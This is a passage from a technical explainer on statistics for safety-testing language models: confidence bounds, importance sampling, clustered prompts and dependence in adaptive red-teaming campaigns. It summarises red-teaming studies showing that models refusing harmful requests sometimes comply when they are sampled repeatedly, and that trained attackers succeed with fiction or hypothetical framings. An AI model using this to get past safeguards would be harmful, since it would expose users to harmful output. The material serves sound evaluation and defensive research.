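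The last term also makes the bound loose in small samples. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing tests of language models and calculating guarantees from the results. Each run of its privacy test used 50 random prompts. For each prompt, a separate verification tool calculated limits on the probability that the model would keep an email address private. These probabilities are fractions, so the researchers used the empirical Bernstein bound. Averaged over ten runs, the 95 percent interval for keeping the address private was 0.39 to 0.90 for a small Llama model and 0.52 to 0.76 for a small Qwen model.

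Most of that width comes from the method. With 50 prompts and the error allowance split between the two ends, the last term alone adds 0.21 on each side, even if all the probabilities are identical. With the same split, the entire margin from Hoeffding's inequality is 0.19 on each side. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, would therefore have given Chaudhary and colleagues narrower intervals whatever their data.

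Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out when this happens. The setting is a language model that extracts names from text, fills in structured records or answers questions, and declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Each answer gets a loss between 0 and 1. *Conformal risk control* chooses a threshold at which an upper bound on the average loss of the given answers is below a target. Writing L for ln(2/delta), Kotte shows that the empirical Bernstein bound is at least as tight as Hoeffding's only if the sample variance is no larger than

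(n/2L) × (√(L/2n) − 7L/(3(n − 1)))².

The expression in the second pair of brackets must be positive, which requires at least 35 answers at Kotte's error allowance of 10 percent. With fewer answers, Hoeffding's bound is always tighter. As the sample grows, the variance limit approaches 1/4, the largest possible variance, so the empirical Bernstein bound is almost always tighter in very large samples.

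In between, which bound is tighter depends on the error rate. With 200 answers scored right or wrong, if 3 percent are wrong, the empirical Bernstein margin is 6.5 percentage points and Hoeffding's is 8.7. If 20 percent are wrong, the variance is 0.16, and the empirical Bernstein margin grows to 10.4 points while Hoeffding's stays at 8.7.

Kotte's experiments on six open-weight models and eight datasets show the same reversal. For targets of up to 20 percent, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence measure and target, and the empirical Bernstein bound certified 72. With a target of 30 percent, Hoeffding's bound certified 42 of 179 and the empirical Bernstein bound certified 35. At Kotte's error allowance and with at least 35 answers, the reversal can't occur for targets below 16.9 percent. A safety tester's tolerated rate is far below that, so the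 empirical Bernstein bound will normally beat Hoeffding's in safety testing. That is a weak reason to use it when the Chernoff bound is available and doesn't require the variance.

Estimating the variance would not have helped Li and colleagues much either. Their differences have a range of 2, which doubles the last term. If they had estimated a variance of 0.025 from the same 100 tasks, their margin would have been 21.7 percentage points, compared with 24.5 from Hoeffding's inequality.

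### Betting against a high average

A newer family of bounds adapts to the variance without such a large fixed cost. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed these bounds for averages of bounded scores, and Kotte uses a version of them. The tester imagines a gambler who bets that the average harm score is below the tolerated level p0. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each score X is revealed, the gambler picks a stake κ, and afterwards the wealth is multiplied by

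1 + κ × (p0 − X).

Low scores increase the gambler's wealth and high scores reduce it. If the true average is p0 or higher, each bet is fair at best, so the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/delta is then at most delta. If delta is 5 percent, a gambler who turns 1 into 20 has enough evidence to certify the model.

The gambler may use only the earlier scores to choose each stake. The stake can't exceed 1/(1 − p0), since a score of 1 would otherwise make the wealth negative. At that maximum, each zero score multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − p0). After n zeros the wealth reaches 20 when (1 − p0)^n falls to 0.05, which is the exact clean-run rule. So when all the scores are zero, the betting method needs no more items than the exact rule, provided that the gambler uses the maximum stake from the start.

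A single score of 1 then leaves the gambler with nothing, and no later run of harmless responses can recover the loss. A stake of 0.5 is safer, because a fully harmful response cuts the wealth roughly in half and about 1,400 harmless ones restore the loss. But a clean run now takes 5,993 items. For yes/no scores with one failure, the best fixed stake is about 0.83 and needs 5,742 items, the same as the Chernoff bound. The exact calculation needs 4,742, so a tester who can fix the sample size in advance still has no reason to bet on yes/no scores.

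The answer is different for graded scores. The table gives the number of items needed to show that the average score is below 0.001 in the two artificial cases used for the empirical Bernstein bound.

| Method | Every score is 0 | Every score is 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff | 2,995 | 19,510 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8,609 | 17,216 |
| Betting, stake 0.5 | 5,993 | 11,985 |
| Betting, largest stake | 2,995 | 5,987 |

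Scores that never vary are an extreme case, and a real gambler who has to allow for an occasional high score would do somewhat worse than the last row. The comparison still shows how much of the empirical Bernstein requirement comes from the bound's fixed last term.

Kotte caps the stake at 0.5, which makes the method at least a factor of two less efficient on a clean run but protects against early losses. In the experiments with targets of up to 20 percent, the betting method certified 80 of the 716 combinations, eight more than the empirical Bernstein bound. Its advantage was greatest when data were scarce. With a tenth of the data available for setting the threshold, it certified 4.2 percent of combinations, compared with 1.9 percent for the empirical Bernstein bound and 1.1 percent for Hoeffding's.

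The final wealth depends on the order of the scores, because the gambler learns from early ones. A tester could therefore reshuffle the data until the model passes. To prevent this, Kotte fixes 22 orderings in advance and uses the lowest final wealth among them, which keeps the guarantee but loses some statistical power.

### Importance sampling

All the methods so far draw items from the distribution that the tester cares about, and when failures are rare almost every item is harmless. *Importance sampling* draws from a different distribution that produces more failures, and then corrects for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of drawing item x under the real distribution and Q(x) its probability under the steered one. Each item gets the weight

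w(x) = P(x) / Q(x),

and the estimate of the failure rate is the average of w(x) × f(x), where f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true rate on average over repeated tests. Its expected value is the sum of Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x) over all items. The Q(x) factors cancel, leaving the sum of P(x) × f(x), which is the failure rate under the real distribution. The only requirement is that the steered distribution Q gives some probability to every failure that P can produce, because the estimate misses any failure that Q can never draw.

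Suppose that 1 percent of the prompts in a pool concern a sensitive subject and that the model fails on 10 percent of them. It never fails on the rest, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A tester draws half of the sample from the sensitive prompts and half from the whole pool. Sensitive prompts make up 50.5 percent of the draws. Each gets a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, and every other prompt gets 0.99/0.495, or 2.

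The model fails on about 5 percent of the steered draws, and multiplying that rate by the weight of 0.02 brings the estimate back to 1 in 1,000. The variance of a single weighted score is 0.000019, about 53 times smaller than the 0.000999 of an ordinary yes/no score. To estimate the rate to within 20 percent, the tester needs about 1,800 prompts, compared with 96,000 under ordinary sampling.

That saving depends on the tester being right about where the failures are. Suppose that sensitive prompts fail only 5 percent of the time and account for half of the failures, with the other half scattered over the rest of the pool. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the scattered failures get double weight, which raises the variance to 0.00101, slightly more than with ordinary sampling. Drawing even fewer prompts from the rest of the pool would have made the weights there larger and the variance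 higher still.

The same problem limits what a tester can conclude from a steered test with no failures, because all the failures could be in the rest of the pool. In that case, each steered draw would find one with probability p0/2, since only half of the sample comes from the whole pool. Ruling this out at 95 percent confidence takes 5,990 prompts without a failure, twice as many as ordinary sampling. No method can reduce that number without an assumption about where failures occur. Steering does reduce the number of prompts needed to estimate the failure rate when there are failures to find.

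### A guarantee for weighted samples

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) turns an importance-sampling estimate into an upper bound on the probability that a simulated vehicle fails when it starts from a random position within a supposedly safe set. The binomial bound doesn't apply because weighted failures are no longer yes/no scores.

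Any guarantee needs a limit on the weights. They obtain one by drawing a share α of the sample from the region where they expect failures and the remaining 1 − α from the real distribution, as in the example with the prompts. Q(x) is then never less than (1 − α) × P(x), so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). Dividing every weighted score by W gives scores between 0 and 1, to which the empirical Bernstein bound applies. Multiplying the result by W again gives an upper bound on the failure rate of

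Z̄ + √(2V × ln(2/delta)/n) + 7W × ln(2/delta) / (3(n − 1)),

where Z̄ and V are the average and the sample variance of the weighted scores.

In a simulation of a small drone, they drew a million starting positions, 15 percent of them from the suspect region, with an error allowance of one in a million. The true failure rate was about 1.37 percent. Their upper bound was 1.38 percent, and the exact binomial bound from ordinary sampling was 1.43 percent. In a simulation of two cars braking, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n for their bound and 1/√n for the binomial bound.

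The improvement appears only in large samples. In the prompt example, W is 2, so the last term of the formula is about 17/n at 95 percent confidence. With the 1,800 prompts that were enough for a good estimate, the upper bound is about 1.1 percent, eleven times the estimated rate. If the results match their expected values, the tester needs about 150,000 prompts before the weighted bound falls below the exact binomial bound from ordinary sampling. A betting bound on the weighted scores could reduce the amount added by the last term, but it would still be subject to the same minimum for a run with no failures.

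Testers who don't know in advance which prompts are risky can learn this from a first round of results if they generate prompts from a template, such as an arithmetic problem with varying numbers. The *cross-entropy method* does this by repeatedly drawing a batch, finding the failures, and shifting the steered distribution towards values that resemble them. The tester should then fix the distribution and draw a fresh sample for the estimate. The weights are easy to calculate because the tester chose both distributions. The method is attractive for very strict targets such as "five nines", a success rate of 99.999 percent, which takes 299,572 failure-free items to certify by ordinary sampling. But if half of the final sample is steered, certification takes about 599,000 failure-free items, so the method is mainly useful for measuring and comparing failure rates.

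### Rare harmful responses to a single request

Language models choose their words at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if a user repeats it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by putting 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it responded harmfully at least once to 74 percent of them.

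Drawing 10,000 responses per request takes a lot of compute, so they used importance sampling. They modified each model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then drew responses from the modified model. They weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. They chose among many possible modifications by using the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests.

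The method's estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. At that rate, 500 ordinary responses would contain no harmful one 95 percent of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester who can only send prompts can't use it.

The close match is good evidence for probabilities of 1 in 1,000 or more, but weaker evidence for those near 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary responses was harmful. A request with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 would be left out 37 percent of the time. The remaining requests are those where ordinary sampling happened to find a failure, so their reference values are too high on average, by about 58 percent at that probability.

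Their results are estimates without an upper confidence bound, and a useful bound would be hard to add because they mix the original and modified models separately for each token (a word or part of a word). The limits on the weights therefore multiply from token to token. If the mixture is half and half for the first 20 tokens and uses only the original model afterwards, a single response could have a weight of up to 2^20, about a million. The last term in the bound of Dietrich and colleagues would then be far above 1 for any realistic sample. Tossing a coin once per response to choose which model writes all of it would limit the weights to 2. This might increase the variance, but it would let the tester calculate a useful upper confidence bound.

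Each estimate also applies to one exact wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ordinary ways, the probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. They then used the estimates for 30 percent of the rewordings to predict accurately how dangerous the worst of the others would be. However, they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups. The test shows that the method can predict how dangerous new wordings of familiar requests are, but it is much weaker evidence about requests the tester has never seen.

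## What happens when the items in a fixed test set resemble one another?

A clean run of 2,995 items shows that a model's harmful-output rate is below 1 in 1,000 only if the items are independent draws. Often they are not, even when the tester chooses every item in advance. Developers write many prompts from one template or reword one request many times, and a model that fails on one version tends to fail on others. Testers also sample several responses to each prompt, and all the responses to a risky prompt share its risk. In both cases the results come in *clusters*, so a clean run is more likely than the binomial formula implies.

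### Variation between prompts and within a prompt

Suppose a tester draws N prompts at random and samples m responses to each. Every prompt has its own probability of a harmful response, and the responses to it are independent once the prompt is known. The variance of the average score over all the responses is then

(V_between + V_within/m) / N.

V_between is the variance of the failure probability from one prompt to another. V_within is the variance of a single response to a given prompt, averaged over prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data variance and prediction variance. For yes/no scores, the two add up to p(1 − p), the variance of a single score.

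The number of responses per prompt, m, divides only the second term. Sampling more responses gives a more precise estimate of how often the model fails on the prompts in the test, but no information about prompts the tester didn't draw. In an example from Miller, the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

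Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, doesn't avoid this limit. In another of Miller's examples, the success probabilities are evenly spread across items, and setting the temperature to zero changes each one to either 0 or 1. V_within falls to zero, but V_between rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so repeated sampling can no longer reduce the total variance.

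Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both terms by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would divide the variance by only 1.34, which narrows the confidence interval by 14 percent. On about 80 percent of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so repeats seldom added anything. The best number of runs per problem is

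√(V_within/V_between × cost of a new problem / cost of a run),

and with their data, repetition pays only when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs.

Other goals can favour collecting more ratings of each item over adding new items. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings on which people disagree, such as how toxic a comment is. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could make the comparison more reproducible. Their main measure is the distance between a model's average rating and the human average on each item, so noise in those averages makes the difference between the models harder to detect. Estimating a harmful-output rate doesn't require comparing averages on each item.

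### The rate on the list and the rate in the population

A tester may want to estimate the model's average failure rate on the particular prompts in the test, or its rate in the population they came from, such as a month of customer requests. In the first case, the prompts are fixed and only the responses vary at random, so the variance of the estimate is V_within/(Nm). In the second, the variance also depends on V_between.

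Zhou and colleagues show that a common shortcut, pooling a model's 495 results as if they were independent, produces an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, because it ignores the clustering. The same interval is about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems on the list, because pooling treats lasting differences in difficulty as random noise. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

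After a clean run, the bounds for the list and for the population can differ even more. Suppose 300 prompts with ten responses each produce no harmful output. On the list, the 3,000 responses are independent trials with unequal failure rates. A clean run is less likely with unequal rates than with equal rates of the same average, so the exact bound for 3,000 trials still holds and puts the list's average rate below 0.1 percent. In the population, the rate per response can't exceed the share of prompts that would produce at least one harmful response in ten. The 300 clean prompts bound that share at 0.99 percent, about ten times the bound for the list.

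A published result has to state which unit it counts. In the Claude 2 example, four of 328 prompts were flagged, and Kaur calculates an exact two-sided 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the rate per prompt. The number of harmful responses is unknown, but if each flagged prompt produced between one and five harmful responses, the total was between 4 and 20, or 0.24 to 1.22 percent of the 1,640 responses. According to the model card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses, which Kaur describes as correlation within a cluster "described in words". Publishing the unit of analysis and the correlation would have resolved the ambiguity.

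### Three systems with the same average rate

Consider three systems that all have a harmful-output rate of 1 in 1,000:

- System A fails with probability 0.001 on every prompt.
- System B fails with probability 0.1 on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest.
- System C always fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest.

The table gives each system's probability of a clean run.

| Test | System A | System B | System C |
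|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, 1 response each | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 300 prompts, 10 responses each | 5.0% | 14% | 74% |
| 300 prompts, 100 responses each | almost 0 | 4.9% | 74% |
| 3,000 prompts, 1 response each | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

For system A, ten responses to one prompt are as informative as single responses to ten prompts, so the probability in the second row is 0.999^3,000. For system B, a randomly drawn prompt gives ten harmless responses with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9^10 = 0.9935, and 0.9935^300 is about 14 percent. The sample contains three risky prompts on average, and each has a 35 percent chance of giving ten harmless responses. With 100 responses per prompt, a risky prompt almost always gives at least one harmful response, but more responses can't reduce the 4.9 percent chance that the sample contains no risky prompt.

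System C is the worst case for any number of responses per prompt. A prompt with failure rate p gives m harmless responses with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most 1 − p. Averaged over prompts, this probability is therefore at most 1 minus the average failure rate, and system C reaches that limit. A tester who makes no assumption about how risk varies between prompts must allow for system C, and so needs 2,995 different prompts however many responses each one gets.

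### The design effect

Correlation gives a measure between these extremes. Let r be the correlation between two results from the same cluster. For responses to one prompt,

r = V_between / (V_between + V_within).

If every cluster contains m results, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by

1 + (m − 1) × r,

which statisticians call the *design effect*. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent results that would have the same variance. If r is 0, every result counts in full. If r is 1, as in system C, each cluster counts as one result.

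For system B, V_between is 0.000099 and V_within is 0.0009, so r is 0.099. With ten responses per prompt, the design effect is 1.89, and the 3,000 responses have an effective sample size of 1,586. Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. In Kaur's example, templates with 25 prompts each and a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, which reduces the effective sample size to 29 percent of the nominal size.

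As a cluster grows, its effective size approaches but never exceeds 1/r. The same limit applies to repeated grading of one item. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times, and the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt.

Measured correlations vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) presents a benchmark with about 45 industrial maintenance questions built from each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule averages 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40, so roughly 5,000 questions provide as much information as 130 independent ones. Miller reports a smaller effect in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

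Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how shared templates affect the variation in test scores. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each school mathematics problem, and recorded how much a small mathematics model's score varied from set to set. The standard deviation was 2.65 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.24 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Intervals calculated as if the problems were independent were about 13.5 points wide in both designs, and their coverage fell from 99 percent in the first to 51 percent in the second.

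Success rates, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, had a correlation of 0.74 between problems from the same template. Given that correlation, the design effect predicts that concentrating the problems on ten templates multiplies the standard deviation of the average by 2.77, but the measured factor was 3.52. Most of the gap arose because the comparison sample drew 100 different templates from a limited pool. This used up much of the pool, so the sample's average varied less than it would have with an unlimited supply. A formula that allowed for this predicted 3.49.

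Software tasks from one code repository resemble each other much less. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories, Qiu found a typical correlation of about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories were only as informative as about 26 chosen at random.

Qiu also tested ways to repair the intervals. Resampling whole templates from the evaluated set raised coverage to 85 percent with ten templates. But when all 40 software tasks came from one repository, resampling repositories gave zero coverage because there was only one to resample. A test with few clusters contains little information about how much clusters differ, so that information has to come from outside the test. Estimating the correlation from separate data and widening the intervals to match brought coverage to at least 93 percent in these concentrated designs.

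*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence for adversarial prompts. It groups prompts by meaning, using numerical representations of the text, and fits a model in which all the prompts in a group have the same success rate. In four sets of attack prompts from Garak, an open-source security scanner for language models, it finds that counting every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, 2,995 prompts with no failures would count as 535, raising the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.56 percent.

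That factor is a count of groups, so it treats the prompts in a group as duplicates. But Angell and colleagues found, when they reworded requests, that prompts with similar meanings can carry very different risks. Llewellyn and colleagues also give each group equal weight, which changes the rate being estimated. In one case this gave an estimated attack success rate of 26 percent, compared with 31 percent when every prompt had equal weight. That difference matters if the prompts were meant to reflect how often users send each kind of request.

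### From effective sample size to the beta-binomial model

The design effect describes the variance of an average, but certification after a clean run depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Kaur therefore describes using the effective sample size in a binomial formula as only a heuristic. For system B, the formula with an effective sample size of 1,586 gives a 20 percent probability of a clean run, while the true probability is 14 percent.

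The *beta-binomial model* describes the clusters themselves. Each cluster has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and the results within it are independent at that rate. Here the beta distribution describes real differences between clusters, whereas in the earlier Bayesian methods it described an opinion about a single rate. The average failure rate is a/(a + b) and the correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). The probability that all m results in a cluster are harmless is

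b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

Raising this to the power of the number of clusters gives the probability of a clean run. For system B's average and correlation, the result is 12 percent, slightly below the true 14 percent because B's risk does not follow a beta distribution. Systems with the same average and correlation can have a clean-run probability anywhere from 6.5 to 14.1 percent, and B is at the top of that range.

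The next table shows how many clean items each of these methods requires to bound the rate below 1 in 1,000 in the running example. Each prompt gets one response, and the prompts are written in families of equal size.

| Prompts per family | Correlation | Beta-binomial | Worst case with that correlation | Effective sample size in the binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2,995 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
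| 10 | 0.1 | 4,290 | 4,610 | 5,690 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 6,075 | 8,100 | 10,200 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10,230 | 15,000 | 16,470 |

When failures are rare and families are equal in size, the heuristic in the last column never requires fewer items than the worst case does, so it is a safe shortcut if the correlation is right. The beta-binomial model requires fewer items but depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A tester can avoid both methods by writing 2,995 unrelated prompts, which takes fewer model responses than any clustered design in the table. None of these methods applies when a red-teamer chooses each prompt after seeing earlier results, because that dependence isn't confined to fixed clusters.

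Estimating the correlation is harder. In a run with no failures, every score is zero, so the scores do not vary between or within clusters and the clustered standard error is also zero. Kaur recommends that developers report either a correlation estimated from the run or an upper limit on it. After a run with no failures, they can report only the upper limit, which has to come from other tests. Those tests must contain failures, so they would probably use a weaker model or a stricter grader, and their correlation could be different.

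A Bayesian analysis can treat the correlation as unknown. Bowyer and colleagues tested this in a second simulation, with questions grouped into tasks. They again drew the average success rate uniformly, but also drew a second number, d, that controlled how similar the tasks were. The correlation within a task is 1/(1 + d), which was above 0.5 in 63 percent of draws. They compared intervals based on the central limit theorem, the bootstrap and Bayesian models, each with and without an allowance for clusters, along with the Wilson and exact intervals.

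Only the clustered Bayesian model, which uses the beta-binomial formula, had the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals based on clustered standard errors still had too little coverage in small samples. However, the comparison favours the Bayesian model because the analysis used the same model and prior distributions that generated the data.

For 300 prompts with ten harmless responses each, that model gives an upper bound of about 0.6 percent, between the 0.1 percent from counting each response separately and the 0.99 percent from counting each prompt once. Where the bound falls in that range depends heavily on the prior for d, because a run with no harmful responses provides little information about the correlation.

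### Repeated sampling in safety tests

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) proposes sampling each prompt many times to find failures that a few responses would miss. Broadwater tested four models on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. One test followed common benchmark practice, with three responses per prompt at temperature zero. The other took 100 per prompt at the same temperature, or 9,000 per model, which another language model graded.

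With three responses per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B had nearly equal safety scores, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 responses, their failure rates were 7.8 and 19.5 percent, counting incoherent answers and answers that don't clearly refuse as failures. The rates of plainly harmful content were 1.3 and 5.4 percent. Broadwater concludes that testing with few responses hides important differences between models.

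The number of responses can't explain the whole gap, because an average over three responses per prompt has the same expected value as an average over 100. Gemma's results from the larger test correspond to about 0.876 on the benchmark's scale, which gives half credit for an answer that is neither harmful nor a clear refusal. The smaller test gave 0.978 on the same prompts. Its 270 responses give a standard error of less than 2 percentage points, so the two tests probably also differed in their scoring or in some other condition.

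More responses reveal more prompts that sometimes fail. The share of prompts with no observed failure was lower in the larger test for all four models, as expected, because extra responses can't erase a failure already observed. Broadwater treats responses as independent, and warns that shared service conditions could make the resulting uncertainty estimates too optimistic. When comparing temperatures, Broadwater resampled whole prompts, which accounts for the clustering of responses within prompts. The design gives a much more precise estimate of the failure rate on the listed prompts than in the population they came from. If all 9,000 responses had been harmless, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.033 percent for the 90 prompts but 3.3 percent for the population.

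The beta model can also predict how many prompts will eventually fail. Systems A and B show why the average rate isn't enough for this: after 1,000 responses to each prompt, 63 percent of prompts would have produced a harmful output from system A, but only 1 percent from system B. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a beta distribution to the success rates of repeated attacks on 159 harmful requests. Their method, SABER, uses the counts of successes directly in the beta-binomial formula, so it allows for the noise in each request's observed rate. For a large number of attempts n, the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful response is approximately

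Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) × n^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter a describes how many requests have a success rate close to zero. If it is small, many requests hold out for a long time.

Feng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of attack method, model and grader. From 100 attempts per request, they used SABER to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that took each request's observed rate as its true rate, and so predicted that a request with no success in 100 attempts would never succeed. In one combination, 92.6 percent of requests had succeeded after 1,000 attempts. SABER had predicted 89.4 percent and the simpler method 77.2 percent.

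This is good evidence that a beta distribution describes how risk differs between prompts when failures are common. In every combination, at least 72 percent of the requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts, so the first 100 attempts gave plenty of successes to fit. The predictions were also for further attempts at requests from the same set, and Feng and colleagues note that the fitted parameters could change with a different set. A clean run would leave no successes to fit, so the likelihood would be highest for a distribution with all its weight at zero, and the method would predict that no request ever succeeds.

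## Are the attempts in adaptive red-teaming independent?

Attempts in *adaptive red-teaming* are generally not independent, because a person or an attacking model chooses each one based on earlier results. Each attempt can therefore depend on everything that came before it. In a fixed test set, by contrast, related prompts form clusters that the tester can identify before the test starts. A *campaign* is one complete adaptive red-teaming effort, from a fresh start until it stops.

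The *conditional rate* of an attempt is the probability that it succeeds, given everything observed so far. If c_i is that rate for attempt i after nothing but failed attacks, the probability that a campaign of n attempts stays clean is

(1 − c_1) × (1 − c_2) × … × (1 − c_n).

The binomial formula uses the same probability p for every attempt. That is wrong if the attacker learns from earlier results, if many attempts use the same idea, if the tester stops when satisfied, or if the developer patches the model and tests it again on related attempts.

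### Learning from earlier results

A red-teamer follows up partial answers and drops approaches that the model flatly refuses, so the chance that an attempt succeeds, given the earlier results, changes during the campaign. Suppose an attacker spends 2,900 attempts learning how a model refuses, with no chance of success, and then makes 100 attempts that each have a 1 percent chance. The campaign has a 37 percent chance of producing no successes. Treating its 3,000 attempts as independent would then give an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the success rate, although the next attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding. Some concentration bounds remain valid under this kind of dependence, but the binomial calculation does not.

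Software testers met this problem earlier with *fuzzers*, which feed large numbers of generated inputs to a program to find bugs. Many fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the code. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that the chance of finding a vulnerability is supposed to rise during such a search, so the outcomes can't be independent and identically distributed. *STADS* (2018) calls the resulting error adaptive sampling bias and finds that it shrinks as discoveries slow down. This is less reassuring for red-teaming, because a red-teamer also learns from refusals and may still be improving after a long run without success. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes later work showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs.

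Adaptation doesn't always help the attacker. In one experiment in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), several adaptive steps produced no more successful attacks than repeating the first step. The conditional rate may have risen very little in that case. The attempts could still be dependent, because the difficulty of a request affects every attack on it.

### Attempts that share an attack idea

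Suppose a red-teamer tries ten families of attack, such as role play or requests disguised as translation, and makes ten attempts with each. Each family independently has a 5 percent chance of always working against this model and otherwise never works. Every attempt then has a 5 percent chance of success. If the 100 attempts were independent, they would all fail with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. But the nine later attempts in each family only repeat the result of the first, so the probability that all 100 fail is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent.

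The upper bound after a clean campaign depends on what the tester counts as a trial.

| Trial | Clean trials | 95% upper bound | True rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 100 | 3.0% | 5% |
| Attack family | 10 | 25.9% | 5% |
| Whole campaign | 1 | 95% | 40% |

The bound in the first row is wrong, and the tester would report it 60 percent of the time. The other two bounds are correct but weak. A red-teamer who knew that each family either always works or never works could try each one once. With 100 families, those 100 attempts would be as informative as the binomial formula assumes. Choosing attempts well can therefore also make a campaign more informative.

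Automated attackers tend to settle on a few ideas. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this in three runs of an experiment with two open-weight models. One model, the attacker, learned to write attacks through reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. The other, the defender, learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. Each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once.

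To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests not used in training. A separate model turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Tava averaged the distances between attacks on the same request. The diversity ratio is this average divided by the untrained attacker's average, so a ratio of 0.75 means the spread is a quarter smaller than before training. Tava decided before training to count diversity as reduced only if the ratio and its whole 95 percent interval were below 0.75 and the attacker remained effective.

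| Round | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Checks that met the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0 of 3 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0 of 3 |
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 3 of 3 |

Run 1 narrowly missed at round 8, when its interval reached 0.754. By round 12, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on 58 to 85 percent of requests, up from 0 to 4 percent before training. Attacks framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14 to 63 percent of successes. The share of near-duplicates among attacks on the same request rose from at most 4.5 percent to between 13 and 21 percent. Diversity fell partly because attacks got longer. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final ratios to about 0.7, with intervals extending above 0.75.

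In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava tested whether the attacker narrows because the defender keeps closing off options. After 12 attacker updates, the ratio had fallen to 0.50 with a defender that never changed, but only to 0.89 with one that kept learning. After 24 updates, the two ratios were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.55. Defender updates therefore seem to delay the narrowing, but each version was run only once, and the two had already diverged before the first defender update. By the end, more than 80 percent of the attacks in both versions began with the same four words.

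These ratios show that later attempts add less variety than earlier ones, but a ratio of 0.63 doesn't mean that 100 attempts count as 63. The effective sample size depends on how similar the attacks' results are, and the ratios only measure how similar the attacks themselves are. For more direct evidence, Tava matched each attack in the follow-up with the most similar attack on the same request in the previous batch. During the first 12 updates, an attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if its match had succeeded.

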